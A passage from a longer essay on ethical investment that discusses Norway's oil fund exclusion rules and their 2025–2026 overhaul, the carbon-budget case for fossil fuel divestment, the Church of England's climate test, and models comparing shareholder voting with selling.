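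At first Norway checked only whether an investment might break international law. *The implications of the ethical guidelines for the Norwegian Petroleum Fund* explains that this ruled out very little, because few treaties forbid investing in companies that do banned things. Politicians and campaigners wanted ethical rules as well. In autumn 2002 the government appointed a committee under Professor Hans Petter Graver, which reported on 25 June 2003. Parliament endorsed its proposals, and the rules took effect on 1 December 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007).

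Graver's committee had to write rules for people with no shared ethical theory. Its report, published in English as the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*, added that many of the fund's owners can't choose who manages it, since some belong to future generations. The committee therefore looked for an "overlapping consensus", the philosopher John Rawls's term for principles that people accept for different reasons. A Lutheran pastor and a Marxist may disagree about why selling landmines is wrong, but both think it is. The method is much less useful when people disagree about whether something is wrong, as Norwegians now do about making nuclear weapons.

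The Norwegian government's original guidelines, adopted in 2004, set up a five-member Council on Ethics. The Council recommended exclusions, the Ministry of Finance made the decisions, and both had to publish what they had done. The ministry could delay publication if the fund needed time to sell the shares sensibly. The board of Norges Bank, the central bank, later took over the decisions.

### Weapons that are wrong in normal use

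The fund's rules exclude some companies for what they make and others for how they behave. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the older wording of both sets of criteria, but not the consequences of meeting them. The product-based criteria cover weapons that "in normal use, violate fundamental humanitarian principles", and key components of such weapons. The ministry's examples are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, weapons that leave undetectable fragments in the body, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

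The words "in normal use" distinguish these weapons from ordinary arms. A soldier can murder a civilian with a rifle, but rifles also have lawful uses. A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode may kill a farmer or a child years later, even if the army was aiming at tanks. Investors can therefore judge the maker without knowing who its customers are. Cigarettes were an easy target for divestment for a similar reason, and the Norwegian criteria also cover tobacco and recreational cannabis.

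A mining company meets the fund's coal criterion if it gets at least 30% of its income from thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn, or, since 2019, if it extracts more than 20 million tonnes of it a year. A huge mining group that earned only a tenth of its income from coal could therefore still meet the criterion because of its tonnage.

Even a product rule can require judgement. A nuclear weapon has hundreds of specially made components, and the Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* says it would have been very difficult to exclude everyone who makes one. In 2017 the Council hired a nuclear weapons expert to help decide which components were key. It had not thought that making a delivery system, such as a submarine that can carry nuclear missiles, was sufficient grounds for exclusion, but politicians decided in 2021 that it was.

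Some companies did stop making cluster munitions. ST Engineering of Singapore announced in 2015 that it had left the business, and Textron, the last American manufacturer, said in 2016 that it would end production. Norway's fund and other investors had excluded both companies for years, but Textron blamed a shortage of orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for sales abroad. The American government had held up a delivery in 2016 to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen. Investors may have added to the stigma that made such approvals difficult.

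The Dutch peace organisation PAX asked Norway to add lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, to the fund's criteria. It also asked Norway to adopt "meaningful human control" as a principle for judging weapons. PAX welcomed how a Norwegian committee dealt with its concerns in 2020, but the criteria still don't name autonomous weapons. The ministry introduces its examples with "including", so the Council could perhaps have applied the criteria to such weapons anyway. But it would have had to argue that they violate humanitarian principles in normal use, which is much harder to show for a weapon that few armies have used than for a landmine.

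### Seriousness and closeness

Conduct-based criteria apply where there is an "unacceptable risk" that a company "contributes to or is responsible for" a serious wrong. The wrongs include serious or systematic human rights violations, serious violations of people's rights in war, severe environmental damage and gross corruption. Since 2021 they have also included selling weapons to states that seriously and systematically break the rules of war, so a company that makes ordinary bombs can meet the criteria because of who it sells them to.

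The Council had to show that the risk of a violation was too high, not prove that one had happened or would happen, and the guidelines give no figure for how high is too high. This vagueness can make a criterion nearly useless. According to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026), the fund has used the criterion on "unacceptable" greenhouse gas emissions against only four companies, all Canadian.

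For the other criteria, the Council relied on a committee led by the law professor Ola Mestad, whose review of the rules appeared in the Norwegian government's *Values and Responsibility* (2020). The committee wanted a high threshold that depended on how serious the violation was and how closely the company was connected to it. A company might be close enough if it could be said to "cause, facilitate or encourage" the violation, but a looser connection was enough if the violation was especially grave and foreseeable. The committee also considered how much the company had contributed and whether it had tried to investigate or prevent the harm.

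The Council used "contribution" in its everyday sense of helping to bring something about, not in the legal sense of complicity. Prosecutors usually have to prove that an accomplice knew what the main offender was doing. The Council needed no such proof because it was advising an investor rather than sentencing anyone.

The Council asked how important a company's contribution was, whether it was sporadic, and whether the company had adapted its products for the conflict. Suppose an army is shelling villages. One manufacturer sold it twenty ordinary lorries five years ago. Another delivers lorries every month, fits them with armour for this campaign and sends mechanics to repair them. The second manufacturer is more closely connected to the shelling on all three points. The first might still have cause for concern if it accepted another order once the shelling was common knowledge.

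This deals with only half the problem of complicity. Torcello, who accused universities of complicity in climate change, needed to show that a shareholder contributes to what an oil company does. The Norwegian rules don't require this. They treat owning shares in a company sufficiently close to a grave wrong as enough for complicity, however the fund acquired the shares and whether or not the company received any of the fund's money. Langtry's argument about agency could fill the gap, but someone who rejects it could accept everything the Council found about a company and still see no reason to sell.

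The Council was most willing to act on uncertain future harm in environmental cases. A company that clears tropical rainforest may promise to replant it, but scientists often can't tell whether the ecosystem will recover. If the area had high conservation value and the damage could be large or long-lasting, the Council applied the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about grave harm does not justify ignoring it. It could find the risk unacceptable even when the national government had approved the project. Yale's committee, by contrast, had been reluctant to object to conduct that respected democratic laws. The Norwegian approach is the more useful precedent for AI because the feared harm also lies in the future, although ecologists have evidence from forests that have already been destroyed.

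### The record from 2015 to 2025

The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases in these eleven years. On its advice, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies, 13 of them because the rules had changed. The bank excluded another 65 for coal without the Council's involvement. It also placed 23 companies under observation, normally for four years, and chose to engage with ten others.

In seven cases the Council recommended excluding a company and the bank put it under observation instead. Both published their reasons, so the disagreements were public.

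The companies the bank excluded on the Council's advice came from 22 countries. Almost a quarter of decisions to exclude companies or place them under observation involved Myanmar, the West Bank, Sudan or Ukraine, and a slightly smaller share of the Council's recommendations concerned the treatment of workers. In labour cases, the Council focused on abuses likely to continue. In corruption cases, it examined what a company had done to prevent new offences, and found future risk the hardest thing to assess.

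The Council also reviewed the excluded companies every year, and 20 of them became eligible for investment again. A company that had stopped making cluster munitions could return, as long as it wasn't doing anything else that warranted exclusion. The chance to return gave managers a reason to change that permanent exclusion would not, though someone who wanted to punish the company would object.

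The excluded companies were not necessarily the worst in the world, partly because a company was less likely to be excluded if journalists were not free to investigate it. The Council hired consultants to inspect factories and plantations, but it couldn't always send them to the places with the worst conditions because the work there was too dangerous. It also had trouble getting information about companies in the Gulf states and China after the fund began investing there.

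### Caterpillar and the biggest companies

The system broke down over the war in Gaza. In August 2025 the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers used there. Norway was in an election campaign, and left-wing parties demanded that the fund sell its stake. *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026) reports that on 25 August the fund announced its exit from five Israeli companies and from Caterpillar, the American company whose bulldozers had demolished houses in Gaza. The American State Department said it was "very concerned".

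Caterpillar had supplied bulldozers but had not demolished the houses itself. If that made it close enough to the army's conduct, a supplier of computing might be too. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the Council would recommend selling the fund's shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, which are among the largest companies in the world and all sold computing services to Israel. Google trains frontier AI models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested billions in Anthropic and OpenAI, so selling the shares would also have removed much of the fund's exposure to AI.

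On the Council's own reasoning, the outcome was far from certain. Ordinary data storage resembles the twenty lorries in the earlier example, whereas a system built to help an army choose targets would resemble the armoured ones. The Council never published an answer, because in early November 2025 the Labour government and four parties of the centre and right voted to suspend its power to recommend exclusions. ICAN Norge, an anti-nuclear campaign group, complains in its timeline *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that parliament skipped the usual committee stage.

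Under the interim rules of 7 November, the Council tells Norges Bank privately about companies that meet the criteria. The bank can talk to them, vote its shares, or sell within its ordinary investment mandate. It can't add companies to the public list, but it can still remove them. If a company in the fund had started making cluster bombs in January 2026, the bank could have sold its shares quietly but could not have formally excluded it. Cecilie Hellestveit, a member of the Council, resigned over the suspension and called the open system of the past twenty years a great success.

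Stoltenberg mainly argued that the fund would stop being the broad global index fund Norway wants if it couldn't own the largest companies. There was also a diplomatic argument. Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* notes that more than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, and the governor of the central bank warned that what wins confidence at home may weaken the fund's position abroad. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) raises a similar concern, that foreigners might mistake the fund's decisions for Norwegian foreign policy.

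These are reasonable worries for a country that pays for much of its welfare state out of the fund. But they undermine the case for a published rule, which was supposed to treat companies alike. Stoltenberg's argument would protect Microsoft because it is big, but not a small bulldozer maker. If cost is a good reason to keep a company, the government could have written a limit into the rules in advance. Changing the rules just when Microsoft was at risk of exclusion looks like a favour, even if the motive was prudence.

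Martin Sandbu, who compared shareholders to a burglar's backers and now writes for the Financial Times, said that weakening the Council would invite Norwegian and foreign interests to put more pressure on the government. As long as an independent council applied a fixed rule, a minister could tell an angry ambassador that the decision was out of the government's hands. That answer did not stop the Americans from complaining about Caterpillar, but it will be even less convincing now that the government has shown it can intervene.

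### The report of October 2026

The government had appointed Gjedrem's committee on the day the interim rules took effect. The committee delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026).

The report recommends that Norges Bank normally try engagement first and exclude a company only if that fails. The Council would stay independent and keep assessing risks, but it would no longer recommend what to do about them. NHH reports that the names of excluded companies and the reasons would stay public. Tollersrud adds that the Council's advice to the bank would not be public, so outsiders would not learn when the bank had kept a company despite the Council's concerns.

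That is a serious loss, because Norges Bank is also responsible for the fund's returns. In the years before the suspension, the bank also made the final decision on exclusions, but the public could see when it rejected the Council's advice. Tveitdal reports that the committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, on the grounds that extensive exclusions could reduce long-term returns. The 2021 revision of the rules had kept ethical assessments independent of financial and political considerations.

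Putting engagement first makes sense for a company that treats its workers badly, since it can treat them better. It also fits Stoltenberg's plans. LO (2026), the Norwegian trade union confederation, reports the minister's assurance that the framework from 2027 will be based on United Nations and OECD standards for responsible business, which encourage companies and investors to use their influence before withdrawing. But the fund has little to gain from engaging with a company whose main business is cluster bombs.

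The most controversial proposal would let the fund invest in a company that makes nuclear weapons if its home country is both an ally of Norway and a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of these weapons. Only the United States, Britain and France qualify. The fund could therefore invest again in Lockheed Martin and the British company BAE Systems.

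Stoltenberg declined to endorse the committee's specific proposals but called the present ban a paradox, because NATO protects Norway with nuclear weapons while Norway can't invest its savings in the companies that make them. Norway is also buying frigates from BAE. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party said the fund existed to secure the welfare of Norwegians' children and grandchildren and should not be an instrument of foreign policy (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026).

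The Red Cross said that investing would send the whole world a deadly signal that these weapons were acceptable. The leader of Labour's own youth wing said Norway could not "rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity". The Greens' finance spokesperson called the proposals completely crazy.

The paradox is less awkward than Stoltenberg suggests. People who think prisons are necessary can still object to investing in private ones, and Norway can likewise accept NATO's protection without wanting a share of the profits. ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers* quotes Gjedrem's bolder argument that it is "ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within the limits of the treaty. But the treaty also recognises China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states, so by that argument it would be ethical for their manufacturers to produce nuclear weapons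 too.

So the proposal depends on the alliance. The alliance may be a good reason for Norway to buy frigates from BAE, but it doesn't fit a criterion about what a weapon does in normal use, because an American warhead would do the same to a city as a Chinese one. A better argument is that nuclear weapons are normally used to deter, since nobody has used one in war since 1945, but this would exempt the Chinese manufacturer too.

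The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the government would consult on the report before making its own proposal. Labour needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and both oppose the nuclear exception. But Labour suspended the old rules over the objections of its left-wing partners. The Conservatives and the Progress Party voted with Labour then, and both have welcomed the idea of investing in these companies.

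## Fossil fuels and the argument from future harm

Norway's Council on Ethics had to estimate how likely a company was to do wrong, but campaigners against fossil fuels thought they could find the answer in the companies' own accounts. An oil company publishes its proven reserves, the oil it is confident of extracting at a profit, and investors buy its shares expecting it to sell that oil. If burning that oil would push global warming past a limit that governments have accepted, the business plan itself is grounds for shunning the company, even if it has never spilled oil or broken a law.

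### McKibben's three numbers

Bill McKibben made this argument famous in July 2012. His organisation, 350.org, announced in *"The Reckoning" in Rolling Stone* (2012) that much of its work over the coming year would follow from it. McKibben's article, *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math* (McKibben, 2012), rests on three numbers.

The first number is 2°C, the limit on warming that governments recognised in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. The second is 565 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide. Scientists estimated that humanity could emit roughly this much more by 2050 and still have a reasonable hope of staying below 2°C, an allowance they call a carbon budget. The third is 2,795 gigatonnes, the amount that would come from burning all the proven coal, oil and gas reserves of companies and of states, such as Kuwait, that act like companies.

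The reserves were about five times the carbon budget, so their owners would have to leave four fifths of the fuel in the ground to stay within the limit. But companies had already borrowed against that fuel, and governments had planned their spending around it. McKibben concluded that the industry could not keep its balance sheets healthy if the world was to have a fairly healthy climate.

The figures came from Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies climate risk for investors. Its *Unburnable Carbon* (2011) also reported that the 200 largest listed coal, oil and gas companies held reserves equivalent to 745 gigatonnes. That figure matters more to shareholders, because it means these companies could exceed the limit by themselves even if every state-owned producer shut down.

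### The budget in 2026

Most campaigners now use the stricter limit of 1.5°C from the Paris Agreement of 2015. The latest budget for that limit is 150 gigatonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The world will emit about 43.3 gigatonnes this year, including emissions from deforestation. At that rate, the budget will last less than four years.

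The estimate of reserves has also risen. Carbon Tracker's *Unburnable Carbon* (2022), a ten-year update, put reserves at about 3,700 gigatonnes. It counted known rather than proven reserves, so some of the increase probably comes from the change of definition.

| Limit | Budget (gigatonnes of CO2) | Reserves (gigatonnes of CO2) | Reserves divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C, in McKibben's article | 565 | 2,795 | 5 |
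| 2°C, from January 2026 | 1,055 | 3,700 | 3.5 |
| 1.7°C, from January 2026 | 525 | 3,700 | 7 |
| 1.5°C, in November 2026 | 150 | 3,700 | 25 |

The January figures come from the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025). The 2°C budget has nearly doubled since 2012, even though emissions of around 40 gigatonnes a year would have used up McKibben's 565 gigatonnes by now.

Carbon budgets change because scientists revise their methods and because they depend on how much risk one accepts. In 2013, Carbon Tracker's *Unburnable Carbon 2* raised the 2°C budget to 900 gigatonnes for an 80% chance of staying within that limit, or 1,075 for a 50% chance. For 1.5°C, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 gigatonnes for a 50% chance and 30 for an 83% chance. Research groups also disagree. For the start of 2026, Indicators of Global Climate Change's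 *Summary of Key Findings* (2026) gives 130 gigatonnes, while the Global Carbon Project gave 170, a difference of almost a year's emissions.

The figure that campaigners print on placards is very uncertain, but that doesn't weaken the case against the companies. Even the 2°C budget of 1,055 gigatonnes would have to be three and a half times larger to allow the world to burn all the known reserves.

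### The four premises

McKibben's arithmetic becomes an argument for shunning a particular company only with some further premises:

1. There is a known limit, and going past it would do serious harm.
2. Investors can calculate what the company will contribute to breaking it.
3. The company's plan is incompatible with the limit.
4. The company has had a fair chance to change its plan and hasn't done so.

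A limit this precise is unusual in ethics, and AI has no obvious equivalent. But the limit is partly a political choice. The NASA scientist James Hansen, whom McKibben quoted, thought that even 2°C would bring disaster in the long run. People are already suffering from warming, which Indicators of Global Climate Change put at 1.37°C in 2025, so the harm is not all in the future.

The world is also about to pass the stricter limit of 1.5°C. In October 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme said a temporary breach was now "inevitable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. The damage grows with every extra tonne, so a world that has missed 1.5°C still has good reason to stop at 1.7°C, and an oil company can't excuse its plan by saying that the world will break the limit anyway. Companies also can't count on removing their emissions later. According to the Global Carbon Project, new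 technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air offset less than 30 minutes' worth of a year's fossil emissions. Still, if campaigners adopt a new limit whenever the world breaks the old one, companies will have less reason to take the next one seriously.

An oil company's potential contribution to climate change is easy to calculate. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning a company's reserves of ten billion barrels would release about 4 gigatonnes. It would be much harder to show that a chemical company's waste had made a particular person ill.

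The third premise is the weakest. Four gigatonnes is less than 1% of McKibben's budget, so this company could sell every barrel without breaking the limit if others held back. Suppose ten equal companies own all the reserves and the budget has room for two of them. Each can say it expects to be one of the two, and although at least eight must be wrong, the size of the budget doesn't determine which eight. An investor therefore needs a rule for dividing up the budget before it can call any one company's plan incompatible with the limit. The excuse is weaker when a company is looking for new reserves. The Conversation's *Unburnable fossil fuels set to leave investors stranded* put the industry's spending on new reserves at $674 billion in one year, when it already had far more than the world could safely burn.

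Without the fourth premise, investors would have to treat two companies with ten billion barrels of reserves each alike, even if one planned to sell all its oil and the other was closing its fields early and building wind farms.

### The Church of England's test

The Church of England turned these premises into a rule. In 2018 its governing assembly, the General Synod, told the Church's investment bodies to sell their fossil fuel shares by 2023 unless the companies could prove they were on a path consistent with the Paris Agreement, according to Church Times' *Commissioners and Pensions Board take a scythe to their oil gas portfolios* (2023).

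The Church relied on the Transition Pathway Initiative to judge the companies. The Initiative compares a company's short-, medium- and long-term targets for cutting emissions with pathways that would keep warming to 1.5°C. In effect, this settles how to divide the carbon budget, because every company has to keep pace with a pathway and none can pass by claiming that its rivals will make the cuts.

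No large oil and gas company passed. On 22 June 2023 the Church Commissioners, who manage a £10.3 billion endowment, added 11 companies to the 20 they had already excluded. Anglican Communion News Service's *Church of England announces major fossil fuels disinvestment plan* (2023) names BP, ExxonMobil, Shell and Total among the 11. The Commissioners also said by the end of the year they would exclude every other company whose main business was finding, producing or refining oil and gas, unless it was in "genuine alignment" with a 1.5°C pathway.

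The Church's Pensions Board announced the same day that it would sell its oil and gas shares and bonds. Its statement emphasised the companies' failure to change (Church of England, 2023). The board had talked to the industry, especially Shell, for a decade. In 2021 it signalled support for Shell's climate plan but asked for more ambition. At Shell's 2023 annual meeting it complained that the company had not strengthened its targets. The board's chief executive, John Ball, said that recent reversals by BP and Shell had undermined confidence that the industry could change. By then the board held only £1.35 million in Shell and about £7 million in the whole industry, so it can't have expected the sale to deprive any company of capital.

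The test's obvious weakness is that it grades targets, which a company can publish and then miss or drop. Six days before the announcement, more than 200 clergy, including ten bishops, had proposed a simpler rule. Their open letter, quoted in Ecojesuit's *Church of England divests and stops investments in oil and gas companies* (2023), said that no company planning to extract new oil and gas could possibly comply with the Paris Agreement. New wells are easier to verify than a company's intentions. But the clergy's rule would also exclude a company that opened one small field while closing ten large ones, which the Church's rule might let through. The big companies failed both tests in 2023, so the choice of rule made no difference to them.

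### Stranded assets

Carbon Tracker's analysts wanted only to warn investors that they might lose money. If governments enforce the limit, companies won't be able to sell most of their reserves, and anyone who has paid for those reserves through the share price has paid too much. Analysts call reserves that lose their value this way stranded assets, and the overpricing a carbon bubble. McKibben borrowed the calculations to challenge the industry itself. Mother Earth News' *Understanding the Math Behind Global Warming* quotes him as writing that self-interest would not start a serious challenge, "but moral outrage just might".

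Campaigners often make the financial and moral arguments together, but the two depend on opposite forecasts. Suppose an oil company is worth $100 billion if it can sell all its reserves and $40 billion if governments enforce the limit. Investors who see a 10% chance of enforcement will value it at $94 billion. If Wexcombe's trustees put the chance at 50%, they should value it at $70 billion and sell. If they think governments will never act, they should value it at $100 billion, which is a financial reason to buy. But they would then also have the strongest moral reason not to invest, because they would expect the company's customers to burn all the reserves.

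Ball combined the two arguments when he said that owning companies that chased short-term profit conflicted with the pension fund's long-term interests. This is true if a hotter world would hurt the fund's other investments, but that risk is different from the risk that oil companies will lose money on reserves they can't sell.

The financial forecast has had a mixed record. In 2013 Carbon Tracker warned that investors could waste $6 trillion on fossil fuel reserves over the next ten years if they ignored carbon budgets. In its 2022 update, it said that over $1 trillion of oil and gas assets risked becoming stranded because of climate policy and the growth of other energy sources. Government policy has stranded few assets so far. Most major producing countries had still not aligned their production plans with climate limits, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that helps to compare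 the two.

Cheap solar power and electric cars may do more. The Global Carbon Project found that these and wind power were meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand in 2026. But investors lose little if oil reserves become unsellable only decades from now. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar of profit in 30 years is worth about ten cents today, so a company's share price would barely change if it could no longer sell the oil it planned to sell in the 2050s.

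A trustee who sold only to avoid stranded assets should be willing to buy the shares back if they get cheap enough, as some American pension funds considered doing with tobacco. Under the moral argument, a low price doesn't justify buying them back, because it doesn't make the company's plan any more compatible with the limit.

### Who burns the fuel

Oil companies burn some of their own product, but drivers, airlines and power stations burn far more. Campaigners often respond with the researcher Richard Heede's finding, cited in *Fossil Fuels* (Mintz-Woo 2022), that 63% of the emissions humans had caused by 2010 trace back to 90 producers. This is weaker evidence of the producers' responsibility than it seems, because most of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel and could also be traced to them.

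A better reply is that sellers can be to blame even if their customers are too. The tobacco industry could say that smokers had chosen the risk, but people who burn petrol mostly endanger others, including people not yet born, so the customer's consent is no defence for the seller. Customers also could not solve the problem alone. Lenferna (2019), in *Equitably Ending the Fossil Fuel Era*, draws on the philosopher Chris Cuomo, who pointed out that household energy and personal travel account for only a minority of emissions. The Pensions Board did take the point about demand seriously, and after selling its oil shares it turned its attention to carmakers, airlines, steelmakers and electricity companies.

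The objection about state producers is stronger. Carbon Tracker found that publicly traded companies own only 1,050 of the 3,700 gigatonnes. Many of the biggest are partly listed arms of the Chinese, Indian, Russian and Saudi states, which have little reason to listen to church leaders. If Shell stopped drilling, Saudi Arabia could pump more oil.

If Shell cut its output by a million barrels a day, however, other producers probably wouldn't replace every barrel. The price would rise, so other producers would sell more but some drivers would use less, and the world would burn less oil, though by less than a million barrels a day. 1,050 gigatonnes is still seven times the 1.5°C budget and about equal to the 2°C budget, so the listed companies' plans are incompatible with the limit whatever the states do. Investors also have some dealings with state producers. The Commissioners' list included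 Pemex, which the Mexican government wholly owns but which sells bonds to investors.

The remaining objection is that investors burn fossil fuels themselves, which the Swarthmore philosopher Hans Oberdiek raised against students at his own college. Lenferna accepts part of it. Under the "Anti-Pollution Principle" in Lenferna's dissertation, people should not use resources in ways that contribute to harming others unless they have strong enough moral reasons, and this applies especially to the rich. But Lenferna thinks that pushing for collective change usually matters more than cutting one's own emissions, so a campaigner may fly to a meeting if the meeting does enough good. This conclusion suits campaigners, and they are rarely the best judges of how much good their meetings do.

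Wexcombe could give a more convincing answer by applying the four premises to itself. If it heats its buildings with gas but has a credible plan to replace the boilers, it meets the standard it sets for oil companies. If it has no such plan, the trustees would need to make one, but their failure to meet the standard would not make the oil company's plan any better.

### The campaign's size and its retreats

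The database that 350.org started in 2012, now run by Stand.earth, lists 1,731 institutions, including 350.org itself. Their assets total about $40.8 trillion, but that figure doesn't measure the value of what they sold. The number of institutions is also a rough guide, since a small family foundation counts as much as New York City.

The database lists Norway's oil fund among its notable commitments. Counting the whole fund would add roughly $2 trillion to the total, although almost all of the fund's climate exclusions concern coal.

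Norway has since suspended new public exclusions, even for coal, and in January 2026 Yale's advisory committee rejected the request to rule out investing in BP, though neither decision depended on the carbon arithmetic.

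## Staying invested, excluding the worst firms or leaving the industry

The Church of England first engaged with oil companies, then kept investments only in those that passed a climate test, and finally left the industry when no large company passed. Most investors have to pick one of these three policies at the start, and there are serious arguments for each.

### Keeping the vote

An investor that sells its shares hands its vote to the buyer, who may care less about the harm the company does. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling with voting in a mathematical model where every company is either dirty or clean. A dirty company does harm worth h, spread across the world, and can become clean at a cost of d, so cleaning up is worthwhile whenever h exceeds d. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight of λ, between 0 and 1. An investor with a λ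 of 0.1 would give up $1 if it brought other people more than $10.

A shareholder who owns a fraction s of a dirty company votes for it to clean up if

λ × [h − (1 − s)d] > s × d

The left side is the benefit to everyone else, net of the other shareholders' losses, multiplied by λ. The right side is the shareholder's own loss. For someone who owns a tiny part of many companies, s is almost zero, and so is the personal loss. Anyone with a λ above zero then votes for the clean-up exactly when h is greater than d. If most shareholders care even slightly about other people, the vote produces the best result for society.

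Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont. In 1984 DuPont chose to release a toxic substance, PFOA, into the Ohio River, where it would do about $350 million of harm, rather than spend $19 million on burning it. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have favoured it only if their λ was above about 0.01. (There is no evidence that the family had any part in the decision.) An investor with $500,000 spread across today's American stock market would lose 19 cents if a company in it spent the same $19 million.

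Selling works much less well than voting in the model. When responsible investors sell, the price falls and selfish investors buy more, so if a tenth of investors sell, fewer than a tenth of companies become clean. Sellers also give up some profit. Nobody sells unless some investors care enough that λ × h is at least three quarters of d. On DuPont's figures, that requires a λ of about 0.04, whereas a vote needs only a majority of investors with a λ above zero.

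Real shareholders rarely get a vote like this. The vote in the model is binding, but American boards can ignore most shareholder resolutions. Everyone in the model also knows h and d, whereas real managers usually know more about both than shareholders do. Sometimes one person controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and such control also limits what shareholder proposals at AI companies can achieve. If most shareholders are selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling is the better strategy.

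The model also leaves out stigma, because it holds people's concern for others fixed. Broccardo and colleagues concede that divestment changes people's minds better than voting does, since newspapers can report on every famous institution that joins a campaign. Campaigners who never expected to move share prices could therefore accept the model and keep campaigning for divestment.

### The record with oil companies

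Shareholders have had some success with resolutions. The share of environmental and social proposals at American companies that won a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021. In *Exit or Voice?*, Saint-Jean (2025) studied the holdings and votes of American mutual funds and found that engagement generally made companies behave more responsibly, especially when directors were up for re-election. Threats to sell worked mainly at companies where the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price.

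At oil companies, investors have mostly won disclosures, promises and seats on the board. The Church Commissioners joined other shareholders in pressing Exxon, BP and Shell, and Chambers and colleagues credit these efforts with securing climate disclosures and some commitments. The investment firm Engine No. 1 got three climate-friendly directors onto Exxon's board. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2024) reports that the campaign cost $30 million, three quarters of the value of the firm's $40 million stake in Exxon. Few endowments could justify spending that much of a holding's value on a campaign to change the company.

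By June 2023 the Commissioners had excluded all three companies. Broccardo and colleagues' model assumes that a company can become clean for less than it is worth, and engagement may have stalled because that assumption does not hold for oil companies. It held for DuPont, which could burn its waste and go on selling chemicals. An oil company can publish its emissions or seal a leaking pipe, but shareholders who ask it to leave most of its oil in the ground are asking it to give up most of its business.

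### Taking no side

Many universities also keep their shares because they see selling them as a political act. The classic statement of this view came from the University of Chicago. In 1966 more than 400 students occupied its administration building over its cooperation with the Vietnam draft. According to the Chicago Maroon, another 200 rallied against its dealings with a bank that had investments in South Africa. The president asked a committee under Harry Kalven, a law professor, to define the university's role in politics.

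The University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967) concluded that a university is "the home and sponsor of critics", not a critic itself, and that it can't take a collective position on a public question without censuring the members who disagree. This is a real danger. A young economist who thinks natural gas should replace coal may hesitate to publish if her university has officially condemned gas companies, and outsiders may wonder whether its other energy research follows the official line.

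But the committee disagreed about property. Gilbert White wanted the university to be able to withhold its participation on matters of great public significance. The economist George Stigler thought it should never use its property to promote moral or political values. Kalven's final text, which was closer to White's view, says that in "the exceptional instance" a university's corporate activities may conflict so badly with "paramount social values" that it must carefully assess the consequences. Stigler added a note of dissent. So the document that opponents of divestment cite most often does not rule it out, although Chicago has consistently refused to divest.

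In *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) count at least 41 major institutions that have adopted neutrality in recent years. They argue that these institutions shouldn't divest, because a university that does so is "speaking with the endowment". They also doubt that any university can divest consistently. Princeton requires a campus consensus before it cuts ties with companies, and it has cut ties with more than 90. But when students asked it to divest over Israel, its committee declined to measure consensus by polls or petitions.

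Harvard's president, Drew Faust, took a similar position on fossil fuels in October 2013, writing that the endowment was a resource and not "an instrument to impel social or political change" (Harvard Magazine, *Faust states Harvard will not divest fossil fuel holdings*, 2013). A columnist in The Harvard Crimson (2013) replied that investing in a controversial industry is a political statement too. That goes too far for index funds, since holding one expresses no opinion about the companies in it, but it is a fair description of trustees' decision to stay invested after they have publicly refused a request to sell.

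Neutrality also conflicts with the argument for keeping shares in order to vote. If selling shares expresses a political opinion, so does voting for a resolution on carbon emissions. A strictly neutral university would have to keep its shares without using them to change the company. Even then it may not avoid controversy, as Stanford found when it abstained in the Ford vote.

In September 2021 Faust's successor, Lawrence Bacow, announced that Harvard had no direct investments in companies that explore for or develop fossil fuel reserves, and did not intend to make any. According to Harvard University's *Climate Change Update on Harvard Action*, his reason was that such investments were not prudent when the economy needed to decarbonise. Indirect investments through private equity funds made up less than 2% of the endowment. The magazine Corporate Knights (2021) called the announcement a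 major reversal and noted that fossil fuels had been 11% of the portfolio in 2008.

Bacow's wording let Harvard change its policy without giving up Faust's principle, since a neutral university can still avoid bad investments. But someone who counts only morally motivated sales as divestment would say that Harvard had not divested. Bacow's wording also covered only "direct" investments. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff point out that Harvard held only about $1.6 billion of its $53.2 billion endowment directly in 2024, and they call such statements by universities disingenuous.

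### Rewarding the better companies

If an investor excludes every oil company, none of them can win the investor back by behaving better. Edmans and colleagues therefore consider an investor who buys shares in a harmful company only if it has reformed. Their model has one company, but the mechanism is easier to see with two.

Suppose Alder and Birch are oil companies with leaking wells. Each is worth $97 billion if a very large fund refuses to own it and $100 billion if the fund buys its shares. Sealing the wells would cost Alder $2 billion. Birch's wells are older, so sealing them would cost $4 billion.

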